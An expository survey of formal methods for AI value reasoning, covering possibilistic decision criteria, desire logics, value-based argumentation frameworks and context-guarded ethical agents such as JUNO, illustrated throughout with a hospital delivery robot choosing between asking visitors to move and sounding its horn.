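An action's score is the lower of its two entries. Asking scores 0.4 in both columns. The horn scores 0.5 and wins if "near" has possibility 0.5, but scores 0.3 and loses if that possibility is 0.7. If the robot knows where it is, the method gives the same four verdicts as the lexicographic ranking, provided the designer swaps the priorities of courtesy and punctuality for routine deliveries. Asking then scores 0.6 and the horn at most 0.4.

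A program can find these scores without listing worlds. The pessimistic utility of an action is the highest α such that the action, together with all knowledge certain to at least degree α, entails every goal with a priority above 1 − α. In the first column, for example, the robot can use "¬theatre" at α = 0.5 to prove that the horn is both safe and punctual. At any higher α it cannot use "¬theatre", so the proof of safety fails.

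These proofs can also serve as explanations. Amgoud and Prade call such a proof an argument for the action and rate it in two ways, by the certainty of its weakest premise and by 1 minus the priority of the most important goal it leaves out. The lower rating is the argument's strength. The argument for the horn gets 0.5 for its weakest premise, the robot's position, and 0.6 for leaving out courtesy. The argument for asking gets 1 and 0.4. An engineer who dislikes the decision to use the horn can see from these ratings that the position estimate needs checking.

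There is also an optimistic criterion, which looks for one outcome that is both plausible and good:

optimistic utility = the maximum, over all worlds w, of min(π(w), satisfaction(w))

Here the horn scores 0.6 and asking 0.4 in both columns. The horn would win even if "near" were fully plausible and "far" had possibility 0.5, since it would still score 0.5. Amgoud and Prade compare the pessimistic and optimistic attitudes using an example from Craig Boutilier, in which someone must decide whether to carry an umbrella under a cloudy sky. Staying dry matters most, but travelling light matters too. The pessimist takes the umbrella however weak the evidence for rain. The optimist leaves it at home if the certainty of rain is lower than the priority of travelling light. For a robot that can endanger a patient, only the pessimistic criterion makes sense as the main rule.

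### One scale for plausibility and value

The horn beat asking because 0.5 is more than 0.4, but the 0.5 is a degree of certainty about a position and the 0.4 reflects how bad it is to be late. Comparing them assumes that plausibility and value share one scale, as Amgoud and Prade openly state. This assumption can decide the outcome. If the designer lowers the priority of punctuality from 0.6 to 0.45, the order of the three values and the robot's beliefs stay the same, but asking now scores 0.55 and beats the horn. Only the order of the degrees matters, but certainties and priorities must be ranked together in that order.

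In *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, Weng (2012) traces the assumption to an axiom that requires every definite result to be exactly as good as some gamble between the best result and the worst. With the priorities above, the hospital would have to agree that a delivery that is certainly late is as bad as one that may go perfectly, with possibility 1, or end in disaster, with possibility 0.6. A hospital manager could reasonably say that there is no answer to how the two compare, but any robot allowed to use its horn under uncertainty acts as if there were one. This robot prefers the horn as long as "near" has a possibility below 0.6, which is also the priority of punctuality. It would be easier to ask the hospital how plausible "near" must be before the robot has to keep quiet, and then set the priority to match.

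Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, tried to do without a shared scale for likelihoods and values. On their rule, one action is at least as good as another if the states where it does at least as well are together at least as likely as the states where the other does at least as well. If the likelihoods are probabilities, however, the rule can produce cycles, as majority voting can. In their example with six possible states, action f does better than g, g does better than h, and h does better than f, each with probability 5/9.

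Replacing probabilities with possibilities removes the cycles, but Dubois and colleagues found that the rule then either decides very little or leads to very risky decisions. The robot example shows both problems. Sounding the horn is better than asking when the robot is far from the theatre and worse when it is near. If "far" has possibility 1 and "near" has 0.99, the robot sounds the horn, because the rule ignores how much worse that would be if the robot were near. If both have possibility 1, the two actions tie. This is strong evidence for a shared scale, especially because two of the paper's three authors helped to develop the method that relies on one.

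Dubois, Godo and Prade (2014), in *Weighted Logics for Artificial Intelligence*, consider the two-base method more problematic when there are several criteria, because the criteria may not share a scale with each other. The robot's priorities already put safety, courtesy and punctuality on one scale before plausibility is considered. The hospital can check each comparison against a concrete case when there are three values and a few degrees of certainty, but with thirty values it would have to accept many comparisons without checking them.

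### The drowning effect

Suppose the robot can also shout at the people in the corridor, and they take just as long to move as when it asks politely. Shouting makes the delivery both late and rude, but its satisfaction is 0.4, the same as for asking, because only the highest violated priority counts. The violation of punctuality "drowns" the violation of courtesy. A robot that uses pessimistic utility therefore has no reason to stay polite once it knows it will be late, whereas even inclusion comparison ranks asking above shouting.

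Drowning affects beliefs too. As Dubois and Prade point out, an agent loses every formula at or below the inconsistency level of its base, even those unrelated to the contradiction. Suppose the robot also believes, to degree 0.3, that the lift is working. When it picks up the beacon, the conflict about its position raises the inconsistency level to 0.5, and the robot loses its belief about the lift as well.

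One way to break the tie between asking and shouting is to look beyond the worst violation. Listed from worst to best, the satisfaction degrees of the three values are 0.4, 1, 1 for asking and 0.4, 0.6, 1 for shouting. The first degrees are equal, and asking wins on the second. Weng reports that Fargier and Sabbadin refined both utilities in a similar way, replacing the minimum and maximum with comparisons that continue past a tie. When the outcomes are known and every value has its own priority, comparing the lists is the same as lexicographic comparison, the rule the robot started with. If several values share a priority, comparing the lists amounts to counting violations at that level, so the result again depends on how finely the designer divides the values.

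Weng also discusses applying the pessimistic utility first and using the optimistic one to break ties. This doesn't help the polite robot choose between asking and shouting, because both options score 0.4 on both utilities. The method only breaks ties between options whose best cases differ, and then it favours the gamble. For example, if "near" has possibility 0.6, asking and the horn tie at 0.4 on the pessimistic criterion, and the optimistic one selects the horn. A hospital would probably prefer asking.

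The designer can also break the tie by adding a formula to the goal base:

(¬delayed ∨ ¬annoyed, 0.7)

Only a delivery that is both late and rude violates it, so shouting drops to 0.3 and the scores of asking and the horn stay the same. This applies a general technique, which Dubois and Prade use to encode "I prefer p to q and q to r" as three goals: p ∨ q ∨ r with the highest priority, p ∨ q with a lower one and p with the lowest. *Towards a possibilistic handling of preferences* also relates prioritised goals to ranked sets of choices and to constraints on a utility function, and treats all of them in possibilistic logic. So the ward sister could rank kinds of delivery directly, and a program could translate her ranking into goals. Each new priority needs a place on the shared scale, though. Adding up penalties would also break the tie, but then several small violations could outweigh a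 large one.

For beliefs, Dubois and Prade describe a repair that gives each formula two degrees, one for how strongly consistent parts of the base support it and one for how strongly they support its negation. The formula about the lift gets 0.3 and 0, so the robot can safely keep it. A more permissive version also accepts a conclusion that follows from a consistent set of formulas if even the least supported formula in the set has more support than the negation of any formula in the set. Conclusions accepted this way never contradict each other.

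### Desires as guaranteed possibility

The goals in the robot's base work as demands, since violating one lowers the score and satisfying one only avoids a loss. A desire for something pleasant works differently. Dubois, Lorini and Prade, in *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*, model it by giving each world w a degree of desirability δ(w), where 0 means indifference, not repulsion. They then use a third measure, called guaranteed possibility:

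Δ(p) = the lowest δ(w) among the worlds w where p is true

To desire p to degree α is thus to find every situation where p is true satisfactory at least to degree α. It follows that

Δ(p ∨ q) = min(Δ(p), Δ(q))

Someone who would be happy with "coffee or tea" should be happy with either. If she likes coffee more, the offer appeals to her only as much as tea does, the minimum of the two, since she may get tea. Belief works the opposite way, since she can be certain that the café will serve coffee or tea without being certain of either. The graded agent architecture of Casali, Godo and Sierra also uses the minimum for disjunctive desires, but treats it as a pessimistic view.

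Certainty and desire also follow opposite rules for conjunctions. The certainty of p ∧ q equals the lower of the certainties of p and q, while the desire for p ∧ q is at least as strong as the stronger of the two separate desires. Paul, who likes cheese and likes wine, should like having both at least as much as having either one.

Suppose the robot desires to save battery charge to degree 0.6 and to finish early to degree 0.3. The desirability of a world is the strength of the strongest desire it fulfils, or 0 if it fulfils none. The robot desires "save charge or finish early" only to degree 0.3. The theory requires at least one world with desirability 0, because an agent that found every world desirable would desire every proposition and its negation. Under this requirement, an agent that desires p to any positive degree does not desire ¬p at all.

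Dubois and colleagues distinguish desires in this sense from goals, which they define as desires that the agent has adopted and committed itself to. For goals they return to the logic of belief, because having goal p and goal q should amount to having the goal p ∧ q. This fits the two-base method, which treats the weights on goals like degrees of certainty.

### What the hospital tolerates and what it wants

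The hospital tolerates a robot that takes the long way round, but it doesn't particularly want one. *Bipolar possibility theory in preference modeling* represents this difference with two bases. One holds prioritised constraints, which describe what people tolerate and how reluctantly, and the other holds positive preferences. For the robot, safety, courtesy and punctuality would be constraints, and saving charge would be a positive preference.

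Because the designer states the two bases separately, they can conflict. The plan that saves the most charge may take the robot past the theatre with its horn sounding, and such a plan has a desirability of 0.6 and a tolerance of 0. The proposed remedy is to limit what is desirable to what is tolerable, for example by capping each world's desirability at its degree of tolerance, which reduces the plan's desirability to 0. The agent then looks for the options that violate the least important constraints and uses its positive preferences to choose among them. Saving charge can therefore never compensate for danger. The robot of Grandi and colleagues behaves similarly at degree of morality 3, where its desires come last.

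The agent can use the positive preferences at that final stage in two ways. If it combines them disjunctively, only the strongest fulfilled desire counts, so a plan that saves charge ties with one that saves charge and finishes early. This is the drowning effect again, with good outcomes instead of bad ones. If the agent counts the fulfilled preferences instead, the plan that does both ranks higher.

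Something can also be desirable and tolerable but out of reach. In *Bipolar Possibility Theory as a Basis for a Logic of Desire*, Dubois, Lorini and Prade define a "realistic desire" as a desire for something that is both satisfactory and, as far as the agent knows, possible. This is close to Lorini's condition of value realism, but it comes in degrees. The robot might strongly desire a clear corridor but consider it only slightly possible at visiting time.

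### Desires with exceptions

The rule for conjunctions is too strong in some cases. Paul would not enjoy his cheese with corked wine. Lorini's party host, Mary, wants to invite Ann and wants to invite Bob, but not both, because the two have just split up. Dubois, Lorini and Prade (2014), in *Nonmonotonic desires*, handle this pattern by replacing fixed degrees with comparisons. Applied to Mary, with a for "Ann comes" and b for "Bob comes", these are:

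- Δ(a) > Δ(¬a) and Δ(b) > Δ(¬b): she would rather have each friend than not.
- Δ(a ∧ ¬b) > Δ(a ∧ b): if Ann comes, she would rather that Bob did not.
- Δ(¬a ∧ b) > Δ(a ∧ b): if Bob comes, she would rather that Ann did not.

The worst world where Ann comes is the one where Bob comes too, since Mary prefers Ann alone. By the first line, that world must be better than the worst world without Ann. Bob coming alone is better than both coming, so the worst world without Ann must be the one where neither comes. Assuming Mary desires nothing more than she has said, this gives three levels: one guest alone at the top, both guests in the middle, and neither guest at the bottom, which has desirability 0.

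The new method ranks more of the options than Lorini's logic, which left the first three incomparable when the value that nobody is embarrassed was added. But Mary may prefer inviting neither friend to inviting both, in which case her comparisons contradict each other, because Δ(a) covers every party with Ann, including the awkward one with both friends.

The method can also restrict a desire to certain circumstances. Suppose the robot has a general desire of degree 0.3 to drive slowly, but a desire of degree 0.6 not to drive slowly on urgent deliveries. If it knows only that it has a delivery to make, only the general desire applies. Once it learns that the delivery is urgent, both apply, and together they would make every world desirable at least to degree 0.3. The robot therefore keeps only desires above 0.3, which leaves the desire not to drive slowly. Dubois and colleagues call the approach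 preliminary and have not yet proved that this procedure always draws the right conclusions from a set of conditional desires.

### Revising desires

A person's desire may start with a bodily state, such as thirst, or with a belief, such as that the sun is out, but a machine's designer has to specify when its desires arise. In their work on desire change, Dubois and colleagues give the example of a care robot whose desire to give an old person medicine arises every day at 4 pm. They distinguish a change of desire from a change of plan. A diner who learns that a restaurant's fish may not be fresh drops the intention to eat sushi there but still likes sushi.

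A new belief rules out worlds and can cause a contradiction, whereas a new desire adds to the worlds that the agent finds satisfactory and can leave it desiring everything. The counterpart of the inconsistency level is therefore the desirability of the least desirable world, which Dubois and colleagues call the level of unacceptability. To adopt a new desire, the agent adds it, calculates this level and drops every old desire at or below it.

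Suppose the robot desires to drive slowly, to degree 0.6, and to keep its screen dim, to degree 0.3. The designer then adds the desire not to drive slowly, to degree 1. Every world would now be desirable to at least degree 0.6, so both old desires would be lost, even though the screen has nothing to do with speed. If the two original strengths were swapped, this minimum would be 0.3 and the desire for a dim screen would survive. A designer who revises a robot's desires therefore has to check whether any weak ones have disappeared, or use a repair like the one for beliefs.

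Revision can reverse a preference, whereas adopting a value in Lorini's logic never does. For example, the robot prefers driving slowly before the revision but prefers not to afterwards.

### Do desires conflict with Lorini's account of values?

In Lorini's logic, valuing φ and valuing ψ does not imply valuing φ ∨ ψ, as the example of the doctor and her two patients shows. In the work on desires, which Lorini co-wrote, desiring φ and desiring ψ is equivalent to desiring φ ∨ ψ.

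| Attitude | Towards φ ∧ ψ, given both φ and ψ | Towards φ ∨ ψ, given both φ and ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Belief or prioritised goal | holds to the lower of the two degrees | holds at least to the higher degree |
| Desire | holds at least to the higher degree | holds to the lower of the two degrees |
| Value in Lorini's logic | need not hold | need not hold |

The two accounts are compatible because they describe different attitudes. If the doctor desired to save the first patient, in the sense of guaranteed possibility, she would find every outcome where that patient lives satisfactory, even the one where the second patient dies. She would surely deny this. Her attitude is closer to two demands, each of which counts against an outcome that fails it. The paper on desire change itself lists moral values separately from desires, preferences and goals.

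Prioritised goals differ from Lorini's values on this point, since an agent with the goals φ and ψ also has the goal φ ∨ ψ. An outcome that violates φ ∨ ψ already violates both φ and ψ, so the extra goal does not lower any score or change any choice unless the designer gives it a higher priority than either part, as with the formula that penalised shouting.

A real conflict arises only if the designer puts a value in the wrong base. If safety and punctuality were desires, with strengths 1 and 0.6, a punctual delivery that endangered a patient would still be desirable to degree 0.6. Far from the theatre, asking and sounding the horn would tie at 1, because both are safe and only the strongest fulfilled desire counts. The robot's three values therefore belong with the prioritised goals, and its wish to save charge with the desires.

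## Resolving value conflicts by defeasible argument

A surgeon and a ward sister can agree on everything that will happen if the robot uses its horn, including that it will save time and annoy visitors, and still disagree about whether the robot should use it. The philosopher Chaïm Perelman observed that people do not disagree over a decision "because they commit some error of logic or calculation". *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) turns this observation into a formal theory and illustrates it with a debate about taxes. Both sides accept that higher taxes would promote equality and lower taxes would promote enterprise, and both regard equality and enterprise as good. They differ only over which matters more, so neither can prove the other wrong, though one may still persuade the other.

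Arguments of this kind are defeasible: they support a conclusion only until something defeats them. The robot may infer that it should sound the horn because the corridor is blocked and the horn clears corridors. If it then learns that the theatre is near, it withdraws the conclusion, although both premises are still true. In deductive logic, by contrast, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Bench-Capon and Modgil explain that a designer cannot write every exception into a rule, because someone can always think of another. "Birds fly", for example, fails for penguins, crippled birds, birds with their feet set in concrete and dead parrots. A program therefore needs a way to decide between conflicting rules. It might follow the more specific rule, or the one issued by the higher authority. In value-based argumentation, it follows the one that serves the more important value.

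### Arguments, attacks and audiences

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung represented a dispute as a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. This abstract argumentation framework leaves out the content of the arguments. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains, so it represents a complete position that someone could defend. If the arguments for asking and for sounding the horn attack each other, there are two preferred extensions, one for each option, and the framework provides no basis for choosing between them.

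Bench-Capon's value-based version assigns each argument a value that it promotes. It also adds audiences, each of which ranks the values in its own way. The ranking determines which attacks succeed:

A defeats B for an audience if and only if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's.

Each audience then has its own preferred extensions, based on defeats instead of attacks. For the robot, four arguments are enough:

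- Horn (punctuality): sound the horn, because the blood will then arrive on time.
- Ask (courtesy): ask people to move, because that annoys nobody.
- Danger (safety): do not sound the horn, because it is dangerous near the theatre.
- Far (fact): the theatre is in another wing.

Horn and Ask attack each other, Danger attacks Horn, and Far attacks Danger. The robot can use Far only when it is true. Fact works like the special value Truth, so every audience must rank it highest. To find what an audience accepts, a program accepts every undefeated argument, removes the arguments these defeat, and repeats both steps on the rest.

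| Audience | Place | Attack that fails | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine: safety, courtesy, punctuality | Far from theatre | Horn on Ask | Far, Ask |
| Urgent: safety, punctuality, courtesy | Far from theatre | Ask on Horn | Far, Horn |
| Routine | Near theatre | Horn on Ask | Danger, Ask |
| Urgent | Near theatre | Ask on Horn | Danger, Ask |

The verdicts match the lexicographic ranking. In the last row, Ask is too weak to defeat Horn, but Danger defeats Horn and so protects Ask.

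In Dung's frameworks, deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred extension is NP-complete. Bench-Capon proves that an audience has exactly one preferred extension if every cycle of attacks includes arguments with different values. The program above then finds it in time linear in the number of attacks. The proof assumes that the audience ranks every pair of values, which Bench-Capon's definition of an audience does not require. For an audience that does not rank courtesy against punctuality, Horn and Ask would defeat each other far from the theatre, leaving two preferred extensions. *From Contexts to Values* (2026) avoids the problem by defining an audience as a strict total order on values.

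### What every audience accepts

Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if only some do. The robot's three values can be ranked in six ways, and each ranking is an audience. Near the theatre, all six audiences accept Danger, four accept Ask, and the two that put punctuality first accept Horn. If the hospital allows only audiences that put safety first, they all accept Ask. The surgeon and the ward sister can therefore agree on what to do near the theatre without settling whether courtesy outranks punctuality. Checking every ranking is easy with three values but much harder with ten, which have 3,628,800 rankings.

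Bench-Capon's main example comes from legal theory. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin by accident, enters the house of another diabetic, Carla, and takes some of hers. The argument that he may do this to save his life promotes life. The objection that he infringes her property rights promotes property, and so does the reply that he can compensate her. Given these arguments, every audience accepts that Hal may take the insulin and must pay for it. A critic then argues that nobody should die because they are too poor to pay, so Hal need not compensate Carla. This argument promotes life, so audiences that rank life above property accept that it defeats the demand for compensation.

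In Dung's framework, the critic's argument would also make Hal's act indefensible, because no accepted argument would then defeat the objection about property. When values are taken into account, every audience still accepts the act. An audience that drops the demand for compensation ranks life above property, so for that audience the objection about property fails anyway.

Facts can be uncertain too. If the robot's route plan and the theatre's radio beacon disagree again, the two arguments about its position attack each other and both have the value "fact", so no ranking of values can decide between them. On an urgent delivery, one preferred extension contains Far and Horn, and the other contains Near, Danger and Ask. Bench-Capon lets the person who needs persuading choose between uncertain facts. If that person is a cautious safety officer, the robot has to ask. Unlike possibilistic logic,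 the framework has no degrees of certainty, so an argument based on a faint beacon signal counts as much as one based on a reliable map.

There are also verdicts that no ranking can produce. Suppose the robot's dispute near the theatre includes one more argument, for turning back, which Horn and Ask both attack. The dispute then has the same structure as an example in *Choosing the Lens* (2026). Whatever values the designer assigns and however an audience ranks them, at least one of Horn and Ask belongs to some preferred extension. An audience therefore cannot reject both as inadequate, as the robot with value thresholds did on an urgent delivery near the theatre.

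### Building arguments from verified plans

The designer wrote the robot's four arguments by hand. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's survey, *Value-based Argumentation*, uses argumentation schemes, which are fixed patterns of reasoning, to connect arguments to values. But someone still has to check that the action would achieve its goal.

Luo and colleagues automate this check with modal logic. The designer supplies a goal, a ranking of the values, and a map of states and actions in which each action has only one possible result. Labels on the map show which values each step promotes or demotes. The formula Do(α)φ means φ is true after action α, so a program can verify whether a plan, or sequence of actions, reaches the goal. If the plan reaches the goal and a step promotes a value, the program creates an argument for the plan. If a step demotes a value, the program creates a blocking argument against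 the plan. Arguments for different plans attack each other, as do arguments for and against the same plan. An attack fails if the attacking argument is based on a lower-ranked value than the argument it attacks.

In one example, a robot fetches medicine from a pharmacy and ranks safety above its own good condition, and good condition above privacy. One route goes through a neighbour's garden, which demotes privacy. Another crosses the road away from the crossing, which demotes safety. The third uses the crossing but goes through water, which demotes the robot's good condition. The robot takes the third route because the argument from safety defeats the objection about getting wet.

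In the hospital robot example, whether the robot has an acceptable plan depends on how its actions are labelled. Suppose asking and sounding the horn keep their earlier labels. On an urgent delivery near the theatre, the safety objection defeats the argument for the horn and the punctuality objection defeats the argument for asking, so the robot has no acceptable plan. To give it one, the designer has to label asking near the theatre as promoting safety, even though asking only leaves the theatre as safe as it was.

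Another problem is that Luo and colleagues' method can recommend a plan with several steps that demotes the most important value, although they conclude that it does not select such plans. For example, when safety is the most important value, a plan may promote it at one step, by letting a patient's bed pass, and demote it at another, by using the horn outside the theatre. The arguments for and against this plan have the same value, so they defeat each other, and one preferred extension recommends the plan.

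### Arguing about facts and comparing plans by values

*Practical reasoning using values* (Teze, Perelló-Moragues and colleagues, 2019) uses arguments to decide whether an action is possible, and values only to choose between plans. Its agent needs a set of facts, defeasible rules, a goal, a possibly partial ranking of values, and a list of actions with their preconditions, effects and promoted values. The rules form a defeasible logic program. To test a conclusion, the program builds a tree containing the argument for it, the arguments that defeat that argument, the arguments that defeat those, and so on. The program accepts an argument if it rejects every argument that defeats it.

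In the paper's example, a policy-maker wants to raise farmers' incomes. Subsidising fertiliser does this but spoils the water. Controls on fertiliser can restore the water, but only if someone supervises how farmers apply it. Monthly farm inspections in a dry region are a reason to think that someone does, and low spending on farmers' training is a reason to think that nobody does. Teze and colleagues prefer the argument from inspections because it uses more information, so the agent can plan a subsidy followed by controls. This is a weak reason to prefer it, since inspected farms in dry regions are not a special case of farms with untrained workers. If the two arguments were equally strong, the agent could accept neither conclusion, so it could not follow the subsidy with controls.

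The system also arranges values in a tree, from general to specific, and uses it to infer preferences that designers haven't stated. A hospital might divide its values into patient care, which includes safety, and good service, which includes courtesy and punctuality. If the hospital ranks patient care above good service, the agent infers that safety outranks both courtesy and punctuality. It can't rank courtesy against punctuality until the hospital states a preference. Designers may state preferences only between values with the same parent. Ranking a value against a more general one above it would make no sense, because promoting the specific value also promotes the general one.

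Comparing whole plans is harder because each may promote several values. Teze and colleagues define five criteria, and oddly, none of them prefers a plan that promotes both safety and courtesy to one that promotes only safety. Each criterion either prefers the plan with safety alone or treats neither as better. One criterion comes from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's work on social choice, where adding a poor alternative to a set can make the set worse. But a plan's values are not alternatives, because the agent gets all of them. Even a simple comparison by set inclusion ranks the safe and courteous plan higher. The framework also doesn't record which values an action demotes, so the fertiliser subsidy isn't penalised for spoiling the water.

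### Letting values limit the available arguments

In ASPIC+, an argument can attack another argument's uncertain premises, the conclusions of its defeasible rules, or the use of those rules. Wallner and colleagues apply their value filter to both the uncertain premises and the defeasible rules. In Bench-Capon's framework, all agents share the same arguments and disagree about which attacks succeed. In Wallner and colleagues' approach, agents may disagree because they can construct different arguments, and their values can remain private. The designer has to provide the premises and rules, along with every agent's thresholds and scores.

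The method also identifies conclusions that agents share for different reasons. Adapted to the hospital, one of the paper's examples has these premises:

- Asking is acceptable.
- The theatre needs the blood at once, which would make asking unacceptable.
- The operation has been postponed, so the theatre does not need the blood at once.
- The theatre has blood in reserve, so it does not need the delivery at once.

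The surgeon's values exclude the premise about reserve blood, and the ward sister's exclude the one about the postponement. Both conclude that asking is acceptable, but they answer the claim that the blood is urgent differently. Wallner and colleagues prove that the arguments all agents accept never attack each other, but these arguments may not defend themselves against other arguments. If the robot received only the shared conclusion, it could not answer someone who insisted that the blood was urgent.

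Because the filter replaces an excluded premise with its negation, the surgeon also accepts that there is no blood in reserve. None of the surgeon's own arguments can challenge this belief, even after someone has checked the fridge. Another agent can attack it, but the method does not yet cover how one agent persuades another to change its values or scores.

### Arguments with several values

In Bench-Capon's framework, each argument promotes exactly one value. Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, let an argument promote several values or none. "Safety is preferred to courtesy" then compares two sets of arguments. It can mean that every argument for safety is better than every argument for courtesy, that the best argument for safety is better than the best for courtesy, or that the worst argument for safety is better than the worst for courtesy.

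A program must also rank arguments that the stated preferences do not mention. Suppose the hospital has said only that safety is preferred to punctuality. An optimistic program, which uses the best-to-best meaning, ranks each argument as high as the preferences allow. Ask goes to the top because no stated preference puts courtesy below another value, and it defeats Horn. The program has in effect ranked courtesy above punctuality, although the hospital stated no such preference. A pessimistic program, which uses the worst-to-worst meaning, ranks each argument as low as possible. Ask and Horn then share the bottom level and defeat each other, which leaves the choice open.

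The comparison can fail even when the values have a clear order. Suppose the robot, far from the theatre, has three options, each with one argument in its favour:

- asking, which is safe and courteous
- sounding the horn, which is safe and punctual
- squeezing past quietly at speed, which is courteous and punctual

The routine ranking puts safety first, then courtesy, then punctuality. If the best argument for safety must be better than the best one for courtesy, the horn must rank above asking, because asking promotes both values. But if the best argument for courtesy must be better than the best one for punctuality, asking must rank above the horn, which is a contradiction. The other two meanings also lead to contradictions. Kaci and van der Torre discuss an example with this structure, where their method puts all the arguments on one level and so discards the ranking. Lexicographic comparison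 puts asking first, the horn second and squeezing past last.

### Disputing what an argument promotes

People may also deny that an option promotes the value its supporters claim. A porter might point out that the lift is broken, so clearing the corridor will not get the blood there any sooner. Verheij can express this objection in DefLog, where → stands for support and × for attack. These can be nested, so one statement can attack the connection between two others:

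broken → ×(horn → punctual)

This means that the broken lift defeats the claim that the horn promotes punctuality. A preference between values works in a similar way, by attacking an attack:

(punctual > courteous) → ×(ask → ×horn)

Verheij applies the method to a Dutch debate about tax relief on mortgage interest. Some liberals argue that the relief distorts the free housing market, and others that it keeps taxes low for people with higher incomes. A single policy can promote one value and demote another, and people can dispute each claim separately.

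Verheij's method does not connect the two formulas above. If the porter is right, the horn no longer promotes punctuality, but the preference for punctuality still protects Horn from Ask. The designer would have to make the second formula depend on the claim the porter disputes, which DefLog's nested conditionals allow.

### Can the ranking be justified?

Value-based argument can explain both why an agent breaks a rule and how it does so. Bench-Capon and Modgil describe a driver whose lane is blocked by a stationary obstacle. Stopping obeys the law but halts progress, and mounting the pavement endangers pedestrians. Crossing into the opposite lane is normally illegal, but if no traffic is coming, it restores progress without reducing safety. The driver can defend this choice by naming the values behind it, and a critic can respond by disputing a fact or the driver's ranking of those values.

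But the method does not show that the value ranking is right. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) models a dispute involving a customer who carelessly shared login credentials. It notes that different courts may rank the values differently, and that the ranking reveals the favoured party before anyone has considered all the arguments. In the robot's case the arguments still matter, because under the same urgent ranking, being far from the theatre changes the verdict from asking to sounding the horn. Far from the theatre, the choice depends entirely on how the audience ranks courtesy and punctuality.

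Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest several sources for a ranking. One is the law. Court decisions often reveal which values judges put first, and a program called AGATHA searches for the theory that best explains a set of cases. Fables and parables can serve the same purpose because they usually make the correct choice obvious. These sources show what a society prefers, which may change or be wrong. Another option is to argue for the ranking itself. In Sanjay Modgil's extended argumentation frameworks, arguments can attack attacks, so "a patient is already on the operating table" could defeat Ask's attack on Horn. Someone may reject that argument too, but the hospital can then discuss a reason rather than a bare ranking.

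They also question whether there must be a single correct ranking. Morality may rule out some orders and leave others open, and they welcome some diversity among agents. The hospital could require every ward to put safety first and let each one choose how to rank courtesy and punctuality. A robot serving two wards would still need a rule for the corridors they share. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) measures how far audiences agree and how much each value affects their agreement, which can help show where such a rule is needed. Far from the theatre, for example, safety's rank makes no difference because every audience accepts the fact that defeats Danger, so the wards would only have to negotiate over courtesy and punctuality.

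## Making value priorities depend on context

Far from the operating theatre, no single ranking of the blocked robot's three values suits every delivery. If courtesy ranks second, the robot asks to pass and waits even when a surgeon needs the blood, but if punctuality ranks second, it sounds the horn at visitors even to deliver stock that nobody needs before evening. The ranking needs to change only with urgency, because the robot's location changes only the horn's effect. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) notes that the context can change between one decision and the next, and argues that agents need ways to be told about contexts or to learn them.

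If values are formulas, the designer can include urgency as a condition in one of them. The fixed list "safe; urgent → punctual; courteous; punctual", compared lexicographically, gives the right result in all four situations. On a routine delivery, every option satisfies the second formula, so courtesy determines the choice. This method is harder to apply when the agent reasons from utilities, orderings or arguments, and a list with dozens of such conditions is hard to check. Conditional preference tables also adapt to circumstances, but they leave the priority between values implicit.

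Researchers who treat context separately use the word to mean a guard formula that changes the agent's values when it is true, a reasoning module with its own language, or a term inside a logical language.

### Guard formulas

*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a situation, one particular problem at one time and place, from a context, a set of situations where the same ethical encoding applies. The encoding is whatever the agent reasons from, such as utilities or obligations. The designer specifies a context by writing a guard formula and a function that updates the encoding whenever the guard is true.

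The first example is a house that saves electricity. Every ten minutes the system checks whether a light is on, and switches it off if the result has a utility above 0. Having the lights off is worth 1. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening, but 0 at night, when people are asleep. In the evening, switching off the light gives 1 − 10 = −9, so it stays on. Switching it off gives 1 at night, and also during the day, because people can see without it.

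The full system, JUNO, combines two existing tools. HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) works out what each action causes and which actions an ethical theory permits. MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages) is a framework for writing agents with beliefs, desires and intentions and verifying their programs. JUNO repeats this cycle:

1. It turns what it perceives into beliefs and drops perceptions that no longer hold.
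2. It infers further beliefs.
3. It returns to a default model and applies the update of every context whose guard is true.
4. HERA uses this model to find the permissible actions, and JUNO selects one, or does nothing if there are none.
5. It carries out the action.
6. It removes beliefs that the action has made obsolete, such as an obligation it has now met.

An update can change utilities, change who benefits from or suffers an effect, and add goals or background facts. Updates never delete goals or facts, so without a return to the default model, a goal added in the evening would still be there the next morning.

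The blocked robot needs two guards. Suppose the default utilities are −10 for danger, −2 for annoyance and −1 for delay. The guard "urgent" changes delay to −3. The guard "theatre" leaves the utilities unchanged but adds the fact that the theatre is near, from which HERA can infer that the horn is dangerous. Far from the theatre, the horn scores −2. Asking scores −1 on a routine delivery, so the robot asks, but −3 on an urgent one, so it sounds the horn. Near the theatre, the horn scores −12, so the robot asks in both cases.

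Dennis and colleagues tested JUNO on a smart home that can turn on lights, switch on a games console or evacuate the residents. The contexts include a fire, a night when people are awake, and a parent who wants to watch television or wrap presents. They ran it with two ethical theories. The utilitarian version did nothing on a normal day, turned on the lights in the evening, and evacuated the house in a fire. If the children were noisy while the parent wanted to do either activity, it switched on the console to keep them quiet.

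The Kantian version forbids using people merely as a means. It switched on the console only for present-wrapping, because the children benefit from the presents but not from the parent's television. Because this theory can only veto actions, on a quiet evening it was as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights, so the team let the utilitarian reasoner choose among the permitted actions. In the hospital, the Kantian version could leave the robot stuck. If stepping aside counts as affecting the visitors, and the blood does not benefit them, it vetoes both asking them to move and sounding the horn.

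### What model checking established

Residents may change the home's contexts while it is running, for example when they change their minds about screen time. Trial and error is a poor way to test changes that might affect safety, so Dennis and colleagues used model checking. A model checker explores every possible run of a system and returns a counterexample if a required property fails. Their runs covered every combination of true and false guards and every sequence of changes between them.

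They used a model checker to prove one property for both the utilitarian and the Kantian versions: whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. The result covers only beliefs and attempted actions, so it doesn't guarantee an evacuation if the smoke detector is broken or a door is jammed. It also covers only the contexts in the program.

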